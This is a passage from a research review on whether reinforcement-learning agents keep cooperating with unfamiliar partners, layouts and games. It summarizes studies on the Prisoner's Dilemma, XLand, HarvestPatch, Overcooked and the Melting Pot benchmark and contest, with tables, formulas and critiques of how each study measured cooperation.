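The final stage was reliable with PPI but not with A2C. With some random seeds, A2C pairs began to cooperate but later switched to mutual defection. The A2C extortioner's behavior was also irregular, which suggests that it had found a weakness specific to its frozen opponent. The evidence for the full sequence is therefore stronger for PPI, although both algorithms produced cooperation in the mixed pool.

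The new method removes several assumptions of the 2024 work.

| | Meulemans and colleagues | Weis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the pool | naive learners and learning-aware agents | one kind of learner and random fixed strategies |
| How a shaped partner adapts | its weights change between episodes | its memory changes within an episode |
| What an agent must observe | many episodes in a row with the same partner | one episode |
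| Training rule | must account for the partner's updates | ordinary reinforcement learning (A2C) or PPI |
| Games | Prisoner's Dilemma, CleanUp-lite | Prisoner's Dilemma |

Both methods still need a mixed pool of partners, which could be difficult to provide in other games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, five random numbers can define a partner, and many such partners react to what the agent does. In Cleanup, a network with random weights would mostly wander. Researchers would have to write or train a varied set of partners, and the result might depend on which ones they chose.

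### Varying the game instead of the partner

*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built for games that are generated at random, so that no two are alike. In each decision, one of two or three players chooses between doing nothing and several options, each of which costs that player $c$ and gives another player $c + b$. The costs, benefits and number of options vary. No action is labelled "cooperate" or the like, so strategies such as tit-for-tat can't be applied directly.

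The agent, called the Bayesian Reciprocator, values other players' payoffs according to how likely it thinks they are to share its own motive:

$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} B_{ij} R_j.$$

$R_i$ is the agent's own payoff, $R_j$ is player $j$'s payoff, and $B_{ij}$ is the agent's estimate of the probability that $j$ is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. The estimate starts at 0.5, and the agent updates it by Bayes' rule after each action it observes.

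Suppose the agent can give up a reward of 1 so that another player gains 3. It does so if $B_{ij}$ is above 1/3, which is true at first. If the other player's selfishness lowers the estimate to 0.25, the agent stops. But it would still give up 1 for the other player to gain 5, because $B_{ij}$ then only has to be above 0.2. The rule adjusts to new payoffs without further training.

The agent also tracks what other players have seen to infer what they probably believe. This lets it distinguish selfishness from justified punishment, which Baker's agents struggled to do.

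Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated evolution in populations of ten, where successful types spread. The Bayesian Reciprocator became more common than selfish and altruistic types when each pair played at least three games. With nine games per pair, it still beat the selfish type when almost 30% of actions were mistakes. It was more sensitive to observation errors in a test where players met only once and judged each other by watching, and selfish players won that test once the error rate reached 7.5%.

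The same settings also worked in two versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one where players move at the same time and one where they take turns. Among the simpler strategies, the most successful cooperator differed between the two versions.

This is good evidence that one rule can support cooperation in many unfamiliar games, but the researchers designed the rule rather than having an agent learn it by reinforcement learning. They also gave the agent every player's payoffs and a list of motives the others might have. All the generated games involve one player helping another, sometimes by giving up some of its own payoff. An agent in Cleanup would first have to work out that staying in the orchard deprives others of apples.

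### XLand and an unfamiliar game of Chicken

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, varied games on a much larger scale and did use reinforcement learning. Their agents live in XLand, a simulated 3D environment with three sources of variety:

- The world can have different terrain, objects and starting positions.
- The game gives each player a goal, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one. Players' goals may be compatible, opposed or a mixture of both.
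- The other players are policies from earlier rounds of training, each pursuing its own goal.

Each agent sees its own goal but not the others' goals, and earns a point for each step in which its goal is met. The training process kept choosing new tasks suited to the agent's current ability. After five generations of training, the final agent earned some reward in every held-out test task that a human could solve. It could also play games such as hide and seek and capture the flag, which it had never trained on.

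The researchers built a version of Chicken to test how the agents handled an unfamiliar social dilemma. They took 13 snapshots of the final agent from different points in training and had every pair play in 1,000 worlds. Later snapshots collaborated more with copies of themselves. The agents tried to dominate more often when their partners were very early snapshots.

This is a case of policy transfer to a new game, because the weights were frozen and the Chicken game was not part of training. But the partners were all versions of the same agent, and Chicken involves greed but not fear. Stooke and colleagues suggest that collaborating with a less capable partner may be harder. The results would also fit an agent that dominates whenever it can do so without consequences.

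In a second test, two agents each had to move one of two spheres to a different floor. An agent could avoid conflict by choosing the sphere that the other didn't need. Later snapshots did this more often when playing with copies of themselves. But both spheres were equally far from the target floor, so avoiding conflict required no extra effort, and the test doesn't show that an agent would give up reward to cooperate.

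### From new partners to new games

Training with many partners seems to teach different abilities from training in many games. The XLand agent had trained in a huge range of games, but it failed a task in which it had to lead another player, programmed to follow it, onto a particular floor. According to Stooke and colleagues, the agent needed to experiment with the other player's behavior but did not. It learned the task after about 30 minutes of further training. Opponent-shaping agents, by contrast, are good at influencing partners in the games they train on.

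An agent that adapts to new partners therefore may not cooperate in new games. In the game that Weis and colleagues' agents played, the same move always meant cooperation. If someone swapped the two moves, a frozen agent might well do the opposite of what it should.

Even an agent that adapted perfectly to every partner in every game would cooperate only when its partners made cooperation worthwhile. Madhushani and colleagues' adaptable agents, for example, tended to exploit cooperators in the game of Chicken.

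A modest first experiment would repeat the mixed-pool training with the moves relabeled at random and the payoffs redrawn in each episode. The agents would need to observe both players' payoffs. Researchers could then freeze the agents' weights and test them under payoffs withheld from training, including some that turn the game into Chicken or a Stag Hunt. They could pair the agents with fixed cooperators, defectors and reciprocators to tell whether the agents had learned to sustain cooperation or only to find the most profitable response.

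## Training on many layouts of HarvestPatch and Overcooked

The agents in XLand trained on varied worlds, games and partners at once, so their results don't show which kind of variety helped. Two other studies of policy transfer focused on layouts. Researchers trained agents on many layouts of a game and tested them in new ones, sometimes with unfamiliar partners. Training on more layouts helped agents cope with new ones. In Overcooked, a cooking game in which players share all rewards, it also helped them work with unfamiliar partners. HarvestPatch was the only social dilemma in either study, and the agents trained on the most layouts of it may have been the easiest to exploit.

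### From one layout to 10,000

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues used HarvestPatch, in which agents could tag each other out with a beam, and three other games. In Traffic Navigation, eight players earn a point for each goal location they reach and lose one for each collision. In Capture the Flag, two teams of two compete. In Overcooked, two cooks put three tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and carry it in a dish to a delivery counter. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points, whoever did the work.

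For each game, a program generated layouts, which the researchers call levels. HarvestPatch levels, for example, had between 1 and 14 patches of apples. The researchers trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and tested them on 100 others from the same program. Every agent in these runs trained in self-play, meaning it played only with copies of itself.

The generalization gap is the difference between an agent's reward on its training levels and on the test levels. The table shows the average test reward per agent, with the gap in brackets.

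| Training levels | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9 (55.5) | 6.3 (59.2) | 0.4 (359.2) | 3.0 (210.6) |
| 10 | 101.0 (14.2) | 28.4 (30.3) | 2.8 (342.8) | 45.0 (177.1) |
| 100 | 110.0 (3.5) | 51.4 (8.4) | 103.0 (248.8) | 128.8 (45.6) |
| 1,000 | 109.8 (4.3) | 58.5 (0.2) | 244.6 (52.0) | 147.7 (11.3) |
| 10,000 | 112.5 (2.2) | 58.9 (0.1) | 274.0 (10.4) | 150.5 (11.2) |

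According to McKee, Leibo and colleagues, the gap approaches zero at around 1,000 levels. But in Overcooked, the gap at 1,000 levels was still about a sixth of the training reward. Some of the narrowing in Overcooked came from agents doing worse on the levels they had trained on, where their reward fell from 360 points with one level to 284 with 10,000.

Training on a single level hurt performance on new levels much more in Overcooked than in HarvestPatch. Overcooked agents trained in one kitchen delivered almost no dishes in others. In HarvestPatch, an agent trained on one level still earned 86% as much reward on new levels as an agent trained on 10,000, probably because collecting an apple takes the same skill on every level.

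Even the 55-point gap in HarvestPatch may be misleading. Levels differ greatly in how many apples they hold, and rewards varied widely across the ten runs with a single training level, with a mean of 152 and a standard deviation of 75. Those ten levels may have held more apples than the test levels. A small gap would not show cooperation either, because a group that stripped every patch on both training and test levels could have no gap.

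### More partners on one layout

The researchers also varied how many agents trained together. They trained populations of one, two, four or eight agents on a single level and drew the players for each episode from the population. To check that larger populations behaved more variously, they introduced a measure called expected action variation:

1. Run episodes with each population and collect a sample of the situations that arise.
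2. Present each situation to every agent many times and record how often it chooses each action.
3. For each pair of agents in a population, measure how much their choices differ, then average over all pairs and situations.

For agents $i$ and $j$ in situation $s$, the difference is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \bigl|\pi_i(a \mid s) - \pi_j(a \mid s)\bigr|,$$

where $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ is the probability that agent $i$ chooses action $a$. If one agent turns left 80% of the time and right otherwise, and another turns left 30% of the time, the difference is 0.5. A population scores 0 if all its agents have the same policy and 1 if no two of them ever choose the same action.

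In HarvestPatch, the score rose from 0.20 with two agents to 0.49 with eight. Different targets for social value orientation also added variety, raising the score of four-agent populations from 0.30 to 0.37.

The researchers then tested the agents in cross-play, where they played with agents that had trained separately. All the agents had trained on the level used for the test. In Overcooked, average reward rose from 200 points for agents that had trained alone to 303 for agents from populations of eight. In HarvestPatch, average reward stayed between 184 and 192 points, with no significant difference between population sizes.

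The HarvestPatch result doesn't rule out an effect on cooperation. Each population size had only five runs, and rewards varied by about 30 points between runs. Individual reward is also a weak measure of restraint, because most of the benefit of leaving an apple goes to other players.

Expected action variation also measures restraint poorly. Two agents that take different routes to the last apple in a patch raise the score, even though both destroy the patch. The most important choice, whether to eat that last apple, arises in few situations and so hardly affects the average. McKee, Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that different actions can lead to the same outcome, and suggest that future work measure differences in strategy directly.

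*PopGen* (2026) used a language model to invent partners with different strategies and write them as programs. In all four environments tested, agents trained with these partners cooperated better with strangers than agents trained with ordinary populations did. The varied strategies helped mainly with the most difficult partners.

### The best-paid agents in HarvestPatch

In the most suggestive HarvestPatch test, the researchers placed one agent among five from a population trained on a different number of levels and recorded that one agent's reward. The reward was highest when the agent had trained on one level and the other five on 10,000, and lowest when the numbers were reversed. This was true on both a familiar level and the held-out levels.

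In Overcooked, an agent earned more on held-out levels if either it or its partner had trained on more kitchens. In HarvestPatch, by contrast, training on many levels seemed to benefit an agent's companions more than the agent itself.

These results and the self-play rewards together suggest that the payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The two numbers in the table are the rewards agents earned on held-out levels when playing with copies of themselves.

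| Agent | Among agents trained on one level | Among agents trained on 10,000 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one level | 96.9 | highest |
| Trained on 10,000 levels | lowest | 112.5 |

If training on 10,000 levels counts as cooperating and training on one level as defecting, the order is $T > R > P > S$. The difference between $R$ and $P$ is only about twice its standard error, so $R > P$ is less certain.

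One explanation is that varied training taught agents to leave apples unpicked, and less restrained agents then ate them. An agent trained on a single level can memorize a profitable route, but one trained on thousands may have to learn how apples regrow. Because it trains only with copies of itself, it never meets a greedier player and has no reason to learn a defense. If this explanation is right, restraint did carry over to new layouts, but other agents could exploit it, as they can exploit the unconditional cooperation of agents with prosocial rewards.

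This explanation is an inference from rewards. The researchers did not report how many patches the agents exhausted, how many endangered apples they ate or how often they tagged one another. Tagging could also explain the rewards. If agents trained on one level tagged others more often, they would do well among peaceful agents, while a peaceful agent among them would spend much of the episode out of the game. The agents trained on many levels might also have harvested more slowly for reasons unrelated to preserving the apples.

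The results count against the explanation that agents trained on one level were simply incompetent in new layouts. Five incompetent harvesters would have left more apples for a competent sixth player, but that player earned the least. To distinguish the remaining explanations, researchers would need to repeat the mixed test while counting tags and endangered apples, and then again with the beam disabled.

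### Conventions in the Dual Destination game

Players in Overcooked have no conflict of interest, but they can still fail to coordinate. Two cooks in a narrow ring-shaped kitchen can work well by both circulating clockwise or both circulating counterclockwise, but they block each other if they go in opposite directions. Agents trained in self-play settle on one such convention and may be unable to work with a partner that has learned another. The usual remedy is to train an agent with a population of varied partners in the kitchen where it will be tested.

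Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchen instead. In their method, cross-environment cooperation, a single agent trains in self-play on a constantly changing set of layouts. They first tested it in a small game called Dual Destination, where two agents start on opposite sides of a grid with two green squares. The agents lose 1 point each step, but both receive 3 points whenever they are on different green squares.

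In the fixed version, each agent can reach either square in three steps. An ideal pair therefore loses 1 point on each of the first three steps and gains 2 on each of the remaining 97, for a total of 191. A pair that started on the squares could earn 200 points, so the ideal pair's score is 191/200, or 0.955.

The researchers compared three ways of training:

- Agents trained in self-play on the fixed layout did badly with separately trained partners, because some pairs had learned that red goes up and blue goes down, and others the reverse.
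- Agents trained with a population of partners on the fixed layout adapted better to strangers there, but failed when the starting positions and green squares moved.
- Agents trained in self-play on random layouts scored 0.931 with strangers on the fixed layout, which the researchers had kept out of their training. On 100 other new layouts, they scored 0.966.

The method worked less well when there were more ways to succeed. In a version with two pink squares as well as two green ones, agents could earn the reward on either color. Cross-environment agents scored only 0.40 with unfamiliar partners on the fixed layout. They still did better than agents trained with a population, which scored 0.25, and ordinary self-play agents, which scored 0.08, though both had trained on that layout. But the result suggests that varying the layout doesn't eliminate private conventions when several solutions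 are equally good.

The agents also needed memory. Without it, they never achieved a positive reward in Dual Destination, even in training. They seem to rely on what happened earlier in the episode, as do the agents that adapt to partners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, although the agents here had practiced only with copies of themselves.

### Billions of kitchens

Most research on Overcooked uses the same five kitchens. To create more, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that keeps only the walls of one of these five and puts the onions, plates, pots and delivery counters in random places. It also randomizes where the cooks start and sometimes rotates the kitchen. The program makes sure that the cooks can complete a soup. It can produce up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ kitchens, of which an agent sees only a tiny fraction in training.

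The researchers compared this method with three others that train in a single kitchen: ordinary self-play, fictitious co-play and Efficient End-to-End Training (E3T). In E3T, an agent learns to predict its partner's actions while playing with a partly random version of itself. Each method used 3 billion training steps. The researchers tested the single-kitchen agents in the kitchens where they had trained, while the cross-environment agents had never trained in the five standard kitchens in their original form.

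Despite this disadvantage, the cross-environment agents scored highest on average when playing with agents trained separately by the same method. On 100 newly generated kitchens, the cross-environment agents still delivered soup, while agents trained with fictitious co-play or E3T scored nothing.

After another 100 million training steps in one standard kitchen, the cross-environment agents did better in that kitchen but worse in the new ones. Specializing can therefore weaken an agent's general ability to coordinate, even within the same game.

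Agents of one kind might do well together only because they all learn the same convention. To rule this out, Jha and colleagues also paired agents trained with different methods. The cross-environment agents did about as well with these partners as population-trained agents did. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, one self-play agent had learned to circulate clockwise and another counterclockwise, and they struggled to work together. A cross-environment agent could work with either. It spent most of its time near the pots, ingredients and delivery counter instead of following a fixed route.

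Varied layouts may also help simply by exposing agents to more situations. A new partner can leave an onion or block a passage where an agent's usual partner never would. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) also trained self-play agents on situations that might arise with unknown partners, and found that this helped separately trained agents coordinate. Some failures with strangers in Overcooked therefore come from unfamiliar situations rather than a deeper inability to adapt to people.

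### Eighty people in two kitchens

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people to play with the agents, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in another standard kitchen, Coordination Ring. Each person played 200-step games with several kinds of agent in random order and rated each agent on seven aspects of cooperation, such as how well it adapted and how frustrating it was.

When playing with people, cross-environment agents scored significantly higher than agents trained with fictitious co-play (p < 0.001), but lower than those trained with E3T. Participants nevertheless preferred the cross-environment agents, rating them the most adaptive, consistent and enjoyable to play with, and the least frustrating. The version with extra training in the test kitchen received significantly better ratings than the fictitious co-play and E3T agents (p < 0.01 for both).

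The agents also collided with people less often than the others did. The researchers suggest that the agents had learned a general norm of keeping out of the way, which pleased their partners but sometimes meant fewer soups. Adapting to a person who plays inefficiently can also lower the score. E3T also had the advantage of training in the kitchens used for the study.

These ratings and scores measure different things, and neither directly measures how much the two players helped each other. A cook can earn a high score by making soup alone, and a cook who contributes little can still be pleasant to play with if it stays out of the way.

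### Kitchens from a different source

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) report a less encouraging result in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*. They trained agents in generated kitchens whose walls were not copied from the five standard kitchens, then tested them in those five. Some agents trained in random kitchens, and others in kitchens that an algorithm had selected, edited or designed to suit the learner.

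Agents trained in random kitchens earned 4 points per episode with the best network, less than the 20 points awarded for a single soup. The most successful method, PAIRED, trains a second network to design the kitchens. Its agents averaged 13 points and delivered at least two soups in only 15% of episodes. Agents trained directly in the five test kitchens earned 217 points.

The researchers then tested agents in 32 kitchens that included mirrored, rotated and narrowed versions of simpler ones. Mirroring or rotating a kitchen doesn't change the best strategy, except for the directions the cooks move, but the agents' rewards varied widely. In what they describe as a preliminary analysis, the researchers also retrained agents with Jha and colleagues' method and tested them in the same 32 kitchens. These agents averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup every 43 episodes.

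Ruhdorfer and colleagues argue that the cross-environment agents had in effect trained on variations of their test kitchens. The kitchen generator's design supports this, because it always starts from the walls of the five standard kitchens and rejects a new kitchen only if its objects are in the same places as in one reserved for testing. The 100 additional test kitchens came from the same generator, so their walls were also familiar. The cross-environment agents coped with new arrangements of objects, but this is much weaker evidence that they could cope with new floor plans.

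Agents can still learn to handle new floor plans. McKee, Leibo and colleagues trained agents on 10,000 kitchens that varied in size, counters and objects, and the agents earned almost as much in new kitchens as in the ones they had trained on. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) also reports some success with agents trained on a selection from 6,000 generated kitchens. Paired with a program that stood in for a human player, they outperformed agents trained by other methods in five unseen kitchens.

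Several differences could explain why Ruhdorfer and colleagues' agents did so much worse.

| | McKee, Leibo and colleagues | Jha and colleagues | Ruhdorfer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training kitchens | up to 10,000, with varied floor plans | up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$, with the walls of the five standard kitchens | new kitchens throughout training, with varied floor plans |
| Can the cooks always make soup? | yes | yes | no, about a quarter of random kitchens are unsolvable |
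| Training steps | 3 billion | 3 billion | about 400 million |
| Main test kitchens | from the same generator | the five standard kitchens, and others from the same generator | the five standard kitchens |

Ruhdorfer and colleagues' agents had less training, and some of it took place in kitchens where no soup could be made. This can't explain the near-zero score of the retrained cross-environment agents, which had trained only in solvable kitchens. The unfamiliar floor plans are a more likely cause of that score. A huge number of kitchens can share the same few floor plans, so the number of training layouts is a poor measure of variety.

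### Varying partners and layouts together

Varied partners and varied layouts each help, but agents did worse when Jha and colleagues combined the two. When they used E3T's partly random partner in changing kitchens, the agents' average reward in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. The researchers suggest that random partners made learning noisier and that the agents needed larger networks and more training.

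Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, succeeded with a different approach. They first trained several cross-environment agents separately and froze them at early, middle and late stages of training. They then trained a new agent with these partners on varied layouts. The new agent also had to predict the state of the game after the next step, which requires anticipating the partner's move.

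They tested it in a foraging game where two agents must reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Cross-environment agents did well with new goal locations when their partners were familiar, but worse when their partners were unfamiliar. When both the locations and the partners were new, they earned about half as much as agents trained with the combined method. Training on varied layouts had not prevented the cross-environment agents from forming private conventions, much as in the four-solution version of Dual Destination.

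The combined method also earned the most in Overcooked, both with separately trained agents and with people, in a study of 73 participants on the Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring layouts. Participants rated its agents more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way. The study did not include E3T, which had earned more than cross-environment agents in the previous human study.

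The agents adapted to their partner's skill even with their weights frozen. In one situation in Coordination Ring, an agent holding an onion can put it in a nearby pot that needs two more onions or a farther pot that needs only one. The agent tends to choose the nearer pot when its partner is skilled, since the partner will probably bring the last onion, and the farther pot when its partner is unskilled, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

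This is good evidence that policies can transfer to new layouts and new partners at the same time, but it doesn't show how much the varied partners contributed. Performance fell when Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, which the ordinary cross-environment agents did not have. The combined method also used about seven times as much training as one cross-environment agent, because its six partners and the final agent each trained for 3 billion steps. The kitchens came from the same generator as in the earlier study, so the floor plans were familiar here too.

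### Coordination without a conflict of interest

None of the Overcooked results show that an agent will give up reward to help someone else, because the game offers no opportunity to do so. Every soup pays both cooks equally. If an agent adds $\lambda$ times its partner's reward to its own, its objective becomes

$$U_i = R_i + \lambda R_j = (1+\lambda)R_i,$$

because $R_i = R_j$. For any positive $\lambda$, this is just the selfish objective on a larger scale, and the best policy is the same. Selfish and prosocial agents therefore have the same reasons to pass an onion or step aside, and nothing in their training distinguishes caring about a partner from caring about soup.

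In HarvestPatch, by contrast, an agent that leaves the last apple in a patch gives up a point that another player can take. An agent that learned to step aside in Overcooked might also step aside for a rival heading toward that apple, which would help the rival destroy the patch. Skill at predicting other players could be useful in either game, but in HarvestPatch an agent could also use it to reach apples before they do.

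The changes between layouts were also limited. Jha and colleagues define a new task as a new starting state with the same rules and rewards. In Overcooked, an onion always goes into a pot, and a delivered soup is always worth 20 points. HarvestPatch levels likewise share their rules for regrowth and tagging. In these experiments, agents never had to notice that cooperating now meant giving up more reward or that a different action now counted as defection.

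Training on varied layouts may not be enough when success depends on helping, even if agents share rewards. In *Certifying cooperation*, Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) studied a game in which agents must cross a grid of lasers to reach their exits. An agent can safely block a laser of its own color so that a teammate can pass. Blocking earns no direct reward, but every agent needs to get out. The researchers used a logic solver to separate layouts the team can complete without help from those where at least one agent has to block a laser for another.

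They trained agents with five algorithms on between 1 and 500 layouts and tested them on new ones. Where help was optional, the average share of agents that reached an exit rose from 31% to 81%, and the whole team succeeded in up to 79% of episodes. Where help was necessary, at most 29% of agents reached an exit on average, and the whole team succeeded in at most 0.4% of episodes. The agents may never have learned to help, in which case there was little to transfer. But an experimenter who counted only individual exits would have seen improvement with more training layouts and could have mistaken it for cooperation.

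The same problem affects Overcooked scores. Molinghen and colleagues point out that kitchen generators usually check only that the cooks can make soup, not that they need each other to do it. In a kitchen where one cook can reach everything, two agents can earn a high reward by working separately and avoiding collisions.

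## Melting Pot and OpenSocialJax as tests of cooperation in unfamiliar situations

Most of the researchers discussed so far designed their own tests, so their results are hard to compare. Two public benchmarks offer common tests that include social dilemmas. Melting Pot tests policy transfer to new partners by having trained agents play a game they know with partners they have never met. OpenSocialJax comes closer to testing transfer to a new game, because agents have to work out the hidden rules of an unfamiliar version of Cleanup or Harvest. So far, however, researchers have used it only on language models, which they did not train in its games.

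### Familiar games with unfamiliar partners

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a collection of 21 games and about 85 tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 tests. The games include Cleanup, several versions of Harvest, and spatial versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. Others are purely competitive or purely cooperative.

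Each test, called a scenario, combines a game with a background population. The game, or "substrate", consists of the map, the objects and the rules. The background population is a set of ready-made agents that fill some of the player slots. Researchers can train their own agents in the game for as long as they like and by any method, but not with the background agents. During the test, the researchers' agents fill the remaining slots and play without further training.

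In some scenarios, a few tested agents join a majority of strangers and have to adapt to their habits. In others, a few strangers join a group of tested agents, which shows whether the group keeps cooperating. The 2021 version also includes tests in which every player is a copy of the same agent. In Cleanup, an agent that only free-rides or only cleans does badly in these tests.

The researchers trained the background agents by rewarding particular acts, then wrote short scripts that switch them from one behavior to another. One Cleanup agent, for example, cleans only when others do. The table shows four of the nine Cleanup scenarios in version 2.0, where the game has seven players.

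| Strangers | Tested agents | Behavior that earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 that clean a lot and rarely eat | 3 | eating apples and never cleaning |
| 3 that never clean | 4 | cleaning together, so that apples grow faster than the free riders can eat them |
| 4 that switch between cleaning and eating every 200 steps | 3 | cleaning while the strangers eat |
| 1 that cleans only if at least three others do | 6 | having at least three agents spend some time cleaning |

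The score is the average total reward of the $m$ tested agents:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i.$$

The strangers' rewards don't count toward the score. To compare scores across games, the researchers rescale them in each scenario so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained directly in that scenario.

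Melting Pot assumes that agents already know the game, so it does not test whether they can handle new maps or rules. Policies can't move between its games, so researchers train new agents for each one. A method's score in a single game measures how well its trained policies transfer to new partners, while its average across games measures how well the method itself transfers from game to game.

### Group reward and selfish reward

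Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms (A3C, V-MPO and OPRE). Each algorithm had a selfish version, which learned from the agent's own reward, and a prosocial version, which learned from the average reward of all players. Each agent trained for a billion steps.

Selfish agents scored higher overall than prosocial ones. In the Stag Hunt, prosocial agents trained with A3C or OPRE did about as well as selfish ones during training, but with strangers they scored closer to an agent acting at random. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Shared rewards also make it harder for an agent to learn which of its actions helped, and can produce lazy agents.

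The order reversed in Cleanup, where only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. So in that environment, a method that makes agents exploitable was still better than one that didn't teach them to cooperate.

Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison in version 2.0, with three training runs per game instead of one. Selfish agents again did better overall, but prosocial agents did best in Cleanup, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and two versions of Harvest: the open-field version and one in which it takes two players to defend a room full of apples.

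The Stag Hunt result changed between the two versions. Agapiou and colleagues also changed the scenarios and added a component to A3C and OPRE that keeps learning stable when rewards vary widely in size. A3C, under a new name, moved from last to first among the three algorithms, and the researchers think the added component was the main reason. If a technical change can reorder the algorithms, a ranking of selfish and prosocial rewards may not be reliable either.

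The comparison also depends on which score is used. In the 2021 experiments, the strangers usually earned more when they played with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. In Chicken they earned much more, although the gains were slightly less equal. An agent that is easy to exploit can lower its own group's score while raising the scores of the strangers it plays with.

Rescaled scores can also be misleading. In Coins, none of the agents that Agapiou and colleagues tested learned to cooperate, but all of them appeared to do well because the random agent did so badly. For example, if a random agent earns −100, a defector 0 and the best agent 10, the defector's rescaled score is 0.91. In the Cleanup scenario with three free riders, the exploiter did no better than a random agent, so other agents' scores look too high.

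### The contest and its winner

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public contest held in 2023 that used Cleanup, Allelopathic Harvest, Territory and an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players prefer different colors of berry but all benefit if most bushes are the same color. In Territory, nine players start in separate rooms and earn rewards by claiming walls.

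The teams could practice on 22 public scenarios, and the organizers ranked them on 51 others. Of the 23 teams in the final evaluation, eight beat the best earlier methods. However, the final scenarios weren't entirely new to the teams, which had received scores on 12 of the 51 for ten days and could adjust their agents in response. The organizers also concluded that the final scenarios may have been too similar to the public ones.

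The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game instead of training its agents. In Territory, its agents began by turning and firing a harmless beam in a fixed sequence, and treated any neighbor that didn't do the same as a stranger. They later broke through walls to claim more territory and attacked strangers within reach. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they preferred to collect the tokens that stand for defection.

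Several other teams looked for ways to tell their own agents from strangers. One team wrote that the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against strangers. The team found it hard to tell them apart, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone. A video from Territory shows two tested agents killing the only stranger and then sharing the territory.

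The scoring rule encouraged this behavior, because whatever an agent takes from a background agent raises the score, and the background agent's loss isn't counted. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the background agents with low rewards, and that the problem was worst with hand-written rules. They had expected agents trained by reinforcement learning not to exploit the difference between the two groups, but had not planned for hand-written agents.

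The top two teams also did very well in some games and badly in others. The organizers concluded that it would have been better to rank teams separately in each game and use several measures of welfare. They planned a successor contest for language models, which *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes.

### Inferring prosocial abilities from scores

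In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which abilities the contest entries had. The organizers had labeled each of the 51 scenarios for 16 possible demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicates and kept only demands that went with lower scores, since a real demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, following conventions, acting under time pressure, dealing with prosocial newcomers and being a visitor among strangers.

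They then fitted a statistical model to each entry's scores. The model has a number $\theta_j$ between 0 and 1 for each ability $j$ and another number, $\rho$, called the base chance. The expected score in scenario $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a product of seven factors:

$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\lambda_{ij}, \qquad \lambda_{ij} = \begin{cases}\theta_j & \text{if scenario } i \text{ has demand } j,\\ \rho & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

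Multiplying the factors means that strength in one ability can't fully make up for the lack of another. For the winning entry, the estimated base chance was 0.837, so its expected score in a scenario with none of the seven demands was $0.837^7$, or about 0.29. Its estimate for reciprocity was only 0.416, so its expected score in a scenario that demanded only reciprocity was about 0.14.

Small differences in the base chance have large effects because the score can include it as a factor up to seven times. One of Team 10's entries has an estimated base chance of 0.76. With that value, the expected score without any demands would be about 0.15 instead of 0.29.

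Tešić and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to 80% of the data and predicting the rest. For most entries, it predicted scores better than the entry's average did. Two other models, which are more flexible and don't estimate abilities, were slightly more accurate. For several entries, none of the models predicted scores well, so they interpreted only the profiles that explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

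This is a fairly easy test. Each data point was an average over five episodes, and the researchers held back individual points instead of whole scenarios. The model was therefore predicting scores for further episodes of scenarios already in its training data. The results don't show how well it would predict an entry's score in a new scenario.

The profiles give little reason to think that the top entries won through prosocial ability. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with prosocial newcomers. A higher base chance distinguished the top entries more consistently, meaning they did well in scenarios where none of these abilities was needed. This was true of some trained agents as well as the hand-written winner. Tešić and colleagues consider it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in such scenarios.

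The winner had one very high estimate, 0.974 for its ability as a visitor among strangers. But the model estimates abilities from the contest score, which doesn't measure what happens to the strangers. An agent that exploits a majority of strangers and one that cooperates with them would both get high estimates.

The model also does not account for differences between the games, as Tešić and colleagues acknowledge. The winner did badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which may partly explain its low estimate for reciprocity.

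### Hidden rules in Cleanup and Harvest

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) varies the games as well as the co-players. Its versions of Cleanup and Harvest have five players, and the map and some of the rules change from one episode to the next.

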